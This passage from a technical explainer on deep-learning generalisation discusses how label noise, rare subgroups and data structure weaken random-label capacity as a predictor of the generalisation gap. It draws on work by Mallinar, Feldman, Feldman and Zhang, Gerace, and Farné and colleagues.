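Momentum makes each step continue partly in the direction of earlier steps. Any two of the three additions brought the accuracies within 0.7 points of each other. Liu and colleagues conclude that regularisation not only chooses between solutions that fit equally well but also steers training away from complicated solutions long before it reaches one. This is compatible with the earlier finding by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues that networks can generalise without explicit regularisation, because plain gradient descent reached a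 reasonably good solution by itself from an ordinary random start, but needed help after training on random labels.

With all three additions, the distance from the pretrained weights was 12.4 times the length of the final weights. The pretrained weights were therefore at least 11 times as long as the final ones, so much of the movement was shrinkage, which weight decay causes directly. But momentum restored almost all of the lost accuracy without penalising large weights, so shrinkage cannot be the only way to escape the effects of pretraining. Momentum also makes the effective steps larger, and Liu and colleagues note that unusually large learning rates might let even plain gradient descent escape. They used standard learning-rate schedules to separate the effect of regularisation from that of step size.

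## How label noise and data structure change the relation

Random-label capacity does not depend on the real labels, so it stays the same however many of them are wrong and whether or not the classes follow the natural groups among the inputs. It also does not show how many kinds of image appear only once in the training set. These three properties of the data all affect the generalisation gap, so the same capacity can go with a small gap on one dataset and a large gap on another.

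### What copying a wrong label costs

Suppose an experimenter redraws a share $p$ of the training labels at random from $k$ classes. A redraw picks the original class one time in $k$, so the fraction of wrong labels is $p(1 - 1/k)$. For $p = 0.2$ and $k = 10$, it is 18%.

The nearest-neighbour method fits all these labels and gives a new image the label of the closest training image. If the closest image always belongs to the same class as the new one, the method makes no errors when the training labels are correct. After the redraw it copies a wrong label 18% of the time, so its error on correctly labelled test images is 18%. More training data does not reduce this error, because 18% of the added labels are wrong too.

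If the closest image belongs to a different class with probability $e$, the error becomes

$$p\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{k}\right) + (1 - p)\,e.$$

For $e = 10\%$, that is 26%.

The size of the gap also depends on whether the test labels are noisy. If the test examples came from the same source as the training data, 18% of them would also have wrong labels. The copied label would then match the test label with probability $0.82^2 + 0.18^2/9 \approx 0.68$, so the gap would be 32 points instead of 18. Experiments on label noise usually use correct test labels, so test accuracy measures how well a network has learned the true classes.

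A vote among several neighbours can outweigh a wrong label. The table shows the effect for two classes when 20% of the training labels are flipped to the other class. It assumes that all the neighbours have the same true class and that the vote on each training image includes that image's own label.

| Neighbours that vote | Training accuracy, random labels | Test error, correct test labels | Gap, test labels as noisy as training labels (points) |
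|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 20.0% | 32.0 |
| 3 | 75% | 10.4% | 10.2 |
| 11 | 62% | 1.2% | 0.8 |

Random-label accuracy ranks the three methods in the correct order of generalisation gap. Without the flipped labels, however, all three have zero error and zero gap, while their random-label accuracies stay the same. In this example, the simple hypothesis holds only because some of the labels are wrong.

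### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

As Zhang, Bengio and colleagues corrupted more labels, their networks' test error rose steadily. A larger training set might in principle undo this increase. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) classifies learning methods by how their error changes as the training set grows without limit.

| Type | Error with unlimited noisy data | A method that fits every label |
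|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the best possible error | Averaging that gives an example at zero distance infinite weight |
| Tempered | Settles above the best possible error but below guessing | One nearest neighbour |
| Catastrophic | Approaches guessing (for classification) or grows without limit (for regression) | Linear regression with as many features as examples |

All the methods in the last column can fit random labels perfectly, so their random-label accuracy does not indicate which type they belong to.

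Mallinar and colleagues trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, including a version with only two classes, animals and vehicles. They flipped different shares of the training labels and used larger and larger training sets. When the networks fitted every training label, their error on correctly labelled test images settled at a level that rose with the share of flipped labels, so their overfitting was tempered. The error rose by about one percentage point for each additional percentage point of flipped labels, as it does for the nearest-neighbour method. Nobody had explained theoretically why the slope should be one.

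Stopping training early changed the type of overfitting. On images of the house numbers 0 and 1, the test error of early-stopped networks approached zero as the data grew, even with substantial label noise. Overfitting was also benign in an MLP trained on MNIST for one epoch, but tempered when the same architecture had fitted every label. Capacity would probably predict this difference if it were measured under each training procedure, since a network fits far fewer random labels in one epoch, but not if it were measured for the architecture alone.

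For kernel regression, which fits real-valued labels, Mallinar and colleagues could calculate the type. A kernel has a list of eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, which indicate how readily it learns each of a series of patterns. If the labels contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the kernel fits them exactly, the squared error on equally noisy test data approaches

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{n}{n - \sum_i L_i^2}, \qquad L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa},$$

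where $n$ is the number of examples and $\kappa$ takes the value that makes the $L_i$ add up to $n$. Each $L_i$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how fully the kernel has learned pattern $i$. If the eigenvalues fall off quickly, most of the $L_i$ are close to 0 or 1. The sum of their squares is then almost $n$, and the error is enormous. If the eigenvalues fall off slowly, the kernel spreads the noise thinly over a great many barely learned patterns, and the error stays close to $\sigma^2$.

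For eigenvalues $\lambda_i = i^{-a}$ with $a > 1$, the sum of squares is about $(1 - 1/a)\,n$, so the error approaches $a\sigma^2$. The Laplacian kernel is tempered because it has $a = (d+1)/d$ for $d$-dimensional inputs. Its error exceeds the best possible by 50% for $d = 2$ and by 10% for $d = 10$. The Gaussian kernel is catastrophic because its eigenvalues fall off faster than any power of $i$.

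Belkin, Ma and Mandal, however, found that the two kernels performed very similarly on real datasets. The types of overfitting describe what happens as the training set grows without limit, and real training sets may be far too small to show it. In simulations by Mallinar and colleagues, the more dimensions the inputs had, the larger the training set had to be before the Gaussian kernel's error began to diverge. Their formula also rests on approximations from statistical physics, and their results on networks come from experiments of moderate size. They leave open whether some networks that fit every label are benign or catastrophic.

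### Why rare examples need memorising

A vote among neighbours can also overrule a correct label, as when an unusual image has ten neighbours from another class. Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that memorising such labels is necessary for low test error if the data contain many rare subgroups.

The theory treats each class as a mixture of subgroups. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from different angles and in different surroundings. A learner cannot reliably predict the label of a subgroup until it has seen an example of it. Some subgroups have only one example in a training set of $n$ examples, which Feldman calls a singleton. A singleton may come from a subgroup that makes up about $1/n$ of the data, in which case its label will help with future examples. It may also come from a far rarer subgroup that will almost certainly never appear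 again. With only one example, the learner cannot tell which kind of subgroup it came from.

One of Feldman's examples, taken here with $n = 50{,}000$, has two labels that follow no pattern across subgroups. Half of the data come from 25,000 subgroups, each of which supplies one example in 50,000. The other half come from 1.25 billion subgroups that are each 50,000 times rarer. The training set then contains about 9,200 useful singletons from the first half and 25,000 useless ones from the second.

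| Learner | Training error | Test error | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises every label | 0% | 34% | 34 |
| Guesses on singletons, memorises the rest | 34% | 43% | 9 |

Memorising the singletons almost quadruples the generalisation gap but lowers the test error by 9 points, so a penalty based on random labels would favour the learner with the higher test error. Memorising one more singleton raises the Rademacher complexity by about $1/n$ but lowers the training error by only $1/(2n)$ on average, because a guess is right half the time. Feldman notes that any valid upper bound that ignores how common the subgroups are has this problem, since it must also hold when memorising singletons does not help.

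The general theorem puts a price on each singleton whose label the learner fails to fit. If $q$ is the frequency of a subgroup, the test error rises above the lowest achievable level by at least

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[q^2(1-q)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[q(1-q)^{n-1}\right]}$$

for each one. This is the expected frequency of a subgroup that has appeared exactly once. Feldman calculated it for a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common subgroup has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. For ten classes, a learner that guesses on all 8,500 singletons gets about 7,650 of them wrong. It therefore adds about 7 points to the lowest achievable error of 15%.

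If no subgroup has a frequency near $1/n$, limiting memorisation does negligible harm to generalisation, even if the training set contains many singletons. Whether limiting memorisation helps or harms therefore depends on how common the subgroups are, which random-label capacity does not reflect.

The theorem also covers wrong labels. Fitting a singleton is still best if its given label is more likely to be right than any other, although not fitting it increases the error less than it would without label noise. When a wrongly labelled example is among many similar ones, the learner can infer the right label from the others, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and can harm generalisation, as in the nearest-neighbour calculation.

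### Measurements of memorised examples

Feldman's 2019 paper introduced the Feldman–Zhang memorisation score, which measures how much more often networks classify an image correctly if they were trained on it. The average score over a training set equals the expected generalisation gap, apart from the tiny effect of training on one fewer example, so a gap of 24 percentage points means an average score of about 0.24. Unlike random-label capacity, which measures how much a network could memorise, the score measures how much it did memorise from real data.

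Computing the score directly would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it by training thousands of ResNet-50 networks, each on a random 70% of the training set. For each image, they compared the networks trained on it with the rest. About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones.

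Feldman and Zhang also looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised the chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Share of the test set in these pairs | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depended on a single training image | 31 of 33 | 774 of 888 | 1,298 of 1,462 |

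Removing the training images in these pairs from CIFAR-100 lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the paired test images, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Such pairs are scarce on MNIST, which fits the theory because handwritten digits vary little and each class has many examples.

Part of the effect on CIFAR-100 comes from near-copies in its test set, since pairs with an influence above 40 points were almost always near-copies or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the pairs had a lower influence, and most of these were similar images from different sources. Four architectures memorised similar sets of images, and the differences between these sets closely followed the architectures' differences in accuracy. What a network memorises on real data therefore seems to depend heavily on the data.

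Differentially private training limits memorisation by restricting how much any one example can affect the trained network. According to Feldman, this makes the gap between training and test error remarkably small but raises the test error. On SVHN, one such method reached 82.7% accuracy, while the same network reached 92.8% without the restriction.

Arpit and colleagues found that regularisation could sharply reduce a network's fit to random labels while barely changing its accuracy on real data, which seems to contradict the theory. Feldman points out that networks trained with almost all of these methods still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly, so they could still memorise the singletons. With the other two methods, training accuracy reached only about 97%, and accuracy on real test data fell together with the ability to fit random labels.

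It is uncertain how far the theory applies to ordinary datasets. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) notes that the theoretical settings may not resemble typical datasets and that memorising errors in the data can harm a network when the noise rate is high. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of their features.

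### How random labels hide the structure of the inputs

Random-label measurements can also fail to reflect how the inputs are arranged. *Gaussian Universality of Perceptrons with Random Labels* (Gerace, Krzakala and colleagues, 2022) calculates the lowest training loss that a linear classifier, such as the perceptron, can reach on $n$ randomly labelled examples of $d$ numbers each, when $n$ and $d$ are both very large and their ratio $\alpha = n/d$ is fixed.

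Their inputs come from a mixture of Gaussian clouds, each with its own centre and its own shape (covariance). For random labels, they proved the following:

- **Clouds of the same shape:** for any convex loss that treats the two labels symmetrically, the lowest loss is the same as for a single cloud of that shape centred at zero. The number of clouds and the positions of their centres make no difference.
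- **No regularisation:** if the clouds have the same shape and the inputs vary in every direction, the shape makes no difference either, provided that the loss function has a unique minimiser.
- **Squared loss with vanishing regularisation:** the lowest loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1/\alpha)$ for $\alpha > 1$ and zero for smaller $\alpha$, even for clouds of different shapes.

The formula for squared loss follows from a short calculation. With $d$ adjustable weights, the classifier can exactly reproduce the part of the label vector that lies in a $d$-dimensional space determined by the inputs. Each of the $n$ labels is $\pm 1$, so the vector's squared length is $n$. Random labels have no preferred direction, so on average $d$ of that squared length lies in the space, whatever the inputs are. Averaging the remaining $n - d$ over the $n$ examples and halving it gives the formula.

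Gerace and colleagues tested the results on MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, after passing the images through fixed transformations such as random features. The training losses matched the predictions for Gaussian inputs almost exactly. The researchers did find small deviations when they constructed a mixture of two clouds of points with very different shapes, but with squared loss these deviations disappeared as the regularisation went to zero.

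The theorems cover the lowest value of a convex loss for linear classifiers, including those that act on fixed features of the input. The number of misclassified examples is not a convex loss, so it is only conjectured that the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers is equally insensitive to data structure. The theorems do not cover networks that learn their own features, and Gerace and colleagues left multi-layer networks for future work. The number of random labels a CNN can fit does differ between photographs and noise images.

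Suppose two classes form clouds of inputs with unit variance in every direction, centred at equal distances on opposite sides of zero. The best linear classifier mislabels 50% of new inputs when the clouds coincide, 16% when each centre is one unit from zero, and 2.3% when each is two units away. The training loss on random labels is the same in all three cases. It therefore gives no information about the distance between the classes, which affects the error on real labels.

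### Learning a rule and its exceptions together

Real tasks can combine a general rule with exceptions that a network has to memorise. English past tenses are an example, since "jump" becomes "jumped" but "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a simplified task of this kind. Each input consists of $d$ random Gaussian numbers. With probability $1 - \varepsilon$, its label is the sign of a weighted sum of these numbers with fixed hidden weights, which is the rule. With probability $\varepsilon$, its label is a coin toss, which the paper calls a fact. The learner does not know which labels are facts.

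Two errors measure the network's performance. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which its prediction differs from the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts in the training set that it gets wrong. Training is identical to learning with label noise. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples are facts, half of them agree with the rule by chance, so a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels contradicts it. Unlike in learning with label noise, the network is also scored on the facts, so a network that ignores them fails half of the task.

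A linear classifier cannot do both parts well. One that had found the hidden weights would get half of the facts wrong, and less regularisation improves its memory at the expense of the rule. Kernel methods can do better, because part of a kernel can store individual labels. Let $K(\rho)$ be the kernel's value for two inputs whose normalised inner product is $\rho$. In high dimensions, different inputs are almost perpendicular, so $\rho$ is close to zero and only the linear part of the kernel matters. Its strength is $\mu_1^2 = K'(0)$. For an input compared with itself, $\rho = 1$ and the kernel has an additional spike of height

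$$\mu_\star^2 = K(1) - K(0) - K'(0).$$

The kernel's linear part learns the rule. The spike lets the kernel store the label of one training input with almost no effect on its predictions for other inputs.

The spike also acts as regularisation. For squared loss, Farné and colleagues derived the regularisation strength $\lambda$ that gives the lowest generalisation error. As long as the result is not negative, it satisfies

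$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right).$$

If the spike alone equals the right-hand side, the best choice is $\lambda = 0$. The kernel then fits every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel can with this loss. The spike's height must be about $0.94\mu_1^2$ with 10% facts and about $1.45\mu_1^2$ with 20% facts, regardless of the amount of data. With a lower spike, the kernel needs more regularisation to learn the rule equally well, and it fails to fit some of the facts. With a higher spike, it fits every fact but learns the rule less well.

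All kernels with a spike can fit any labels as $\lambda$ approaches zero, so random-label capacity does not distinguish them. The gap between training and generalisation error is not a reliable guide here either. With 10% facts and about 2.2 examples per dimension, a linear classifier and two common kernels all reached a generalisation error of 20.8% at their best regularisation, close to the theoretical optimum of 20.1%. They had learned the rule equally well, but their training errors and gaps differed because they memorised different numbers of facts. With the hinge loss, which penalises only examples that the classifier gets wrong or nearly wrong, no kernel achieved both the best generalisation and perfect memorisation, but some came close.

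Given enough data, kernel regression with squared loss can learn the rule to any accuracy while storing every fact. When 20% of the examples are facts, its generalisation error is about $0.38\sqrt{d/n}$ for $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, or 3.8% with 100 examples per dimension. This is benign overfitting. Mallinar and colleagues found that the Laplacian kernel's overfitting is tempered, but they kept the dimension fixed, while Farné and colleagues let it grow with the dataset. The two results are consistent because the Laplacian kernel's excess error shrinks as the dimension grows. The theoretically optimal error falls faster, in proportion to $d/n$. Farné and colleagues do not know whether any network can match that rate and still remember the facts.

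Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10. Cats and dogs kept their real labels, and automobiles, which made up 20% of the 6,144 training images, received random ones. The researchers trained each CNN, froze all its layers except the last, and then refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With random, untrained features, the amount of regularisation that worked best on new cats and dogs left a substantial share of the automobile labels unmemorised. A trained two-layer CNN memorised more of them. A four-layer CNN memorised all of them at its best test error, which was also lower.

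The experiment is easier than the Gaussian task in one respect. All the exceptions are automobiles, so a network can learn to tell automobiles from animals and then memorise the automobile labels separately. In the Gaussian task, nothing about an input indicates whether its label follows the rule. Farné and colleagues do not claim that depth caused the improvement, and their theory does not explain how training produced these features.
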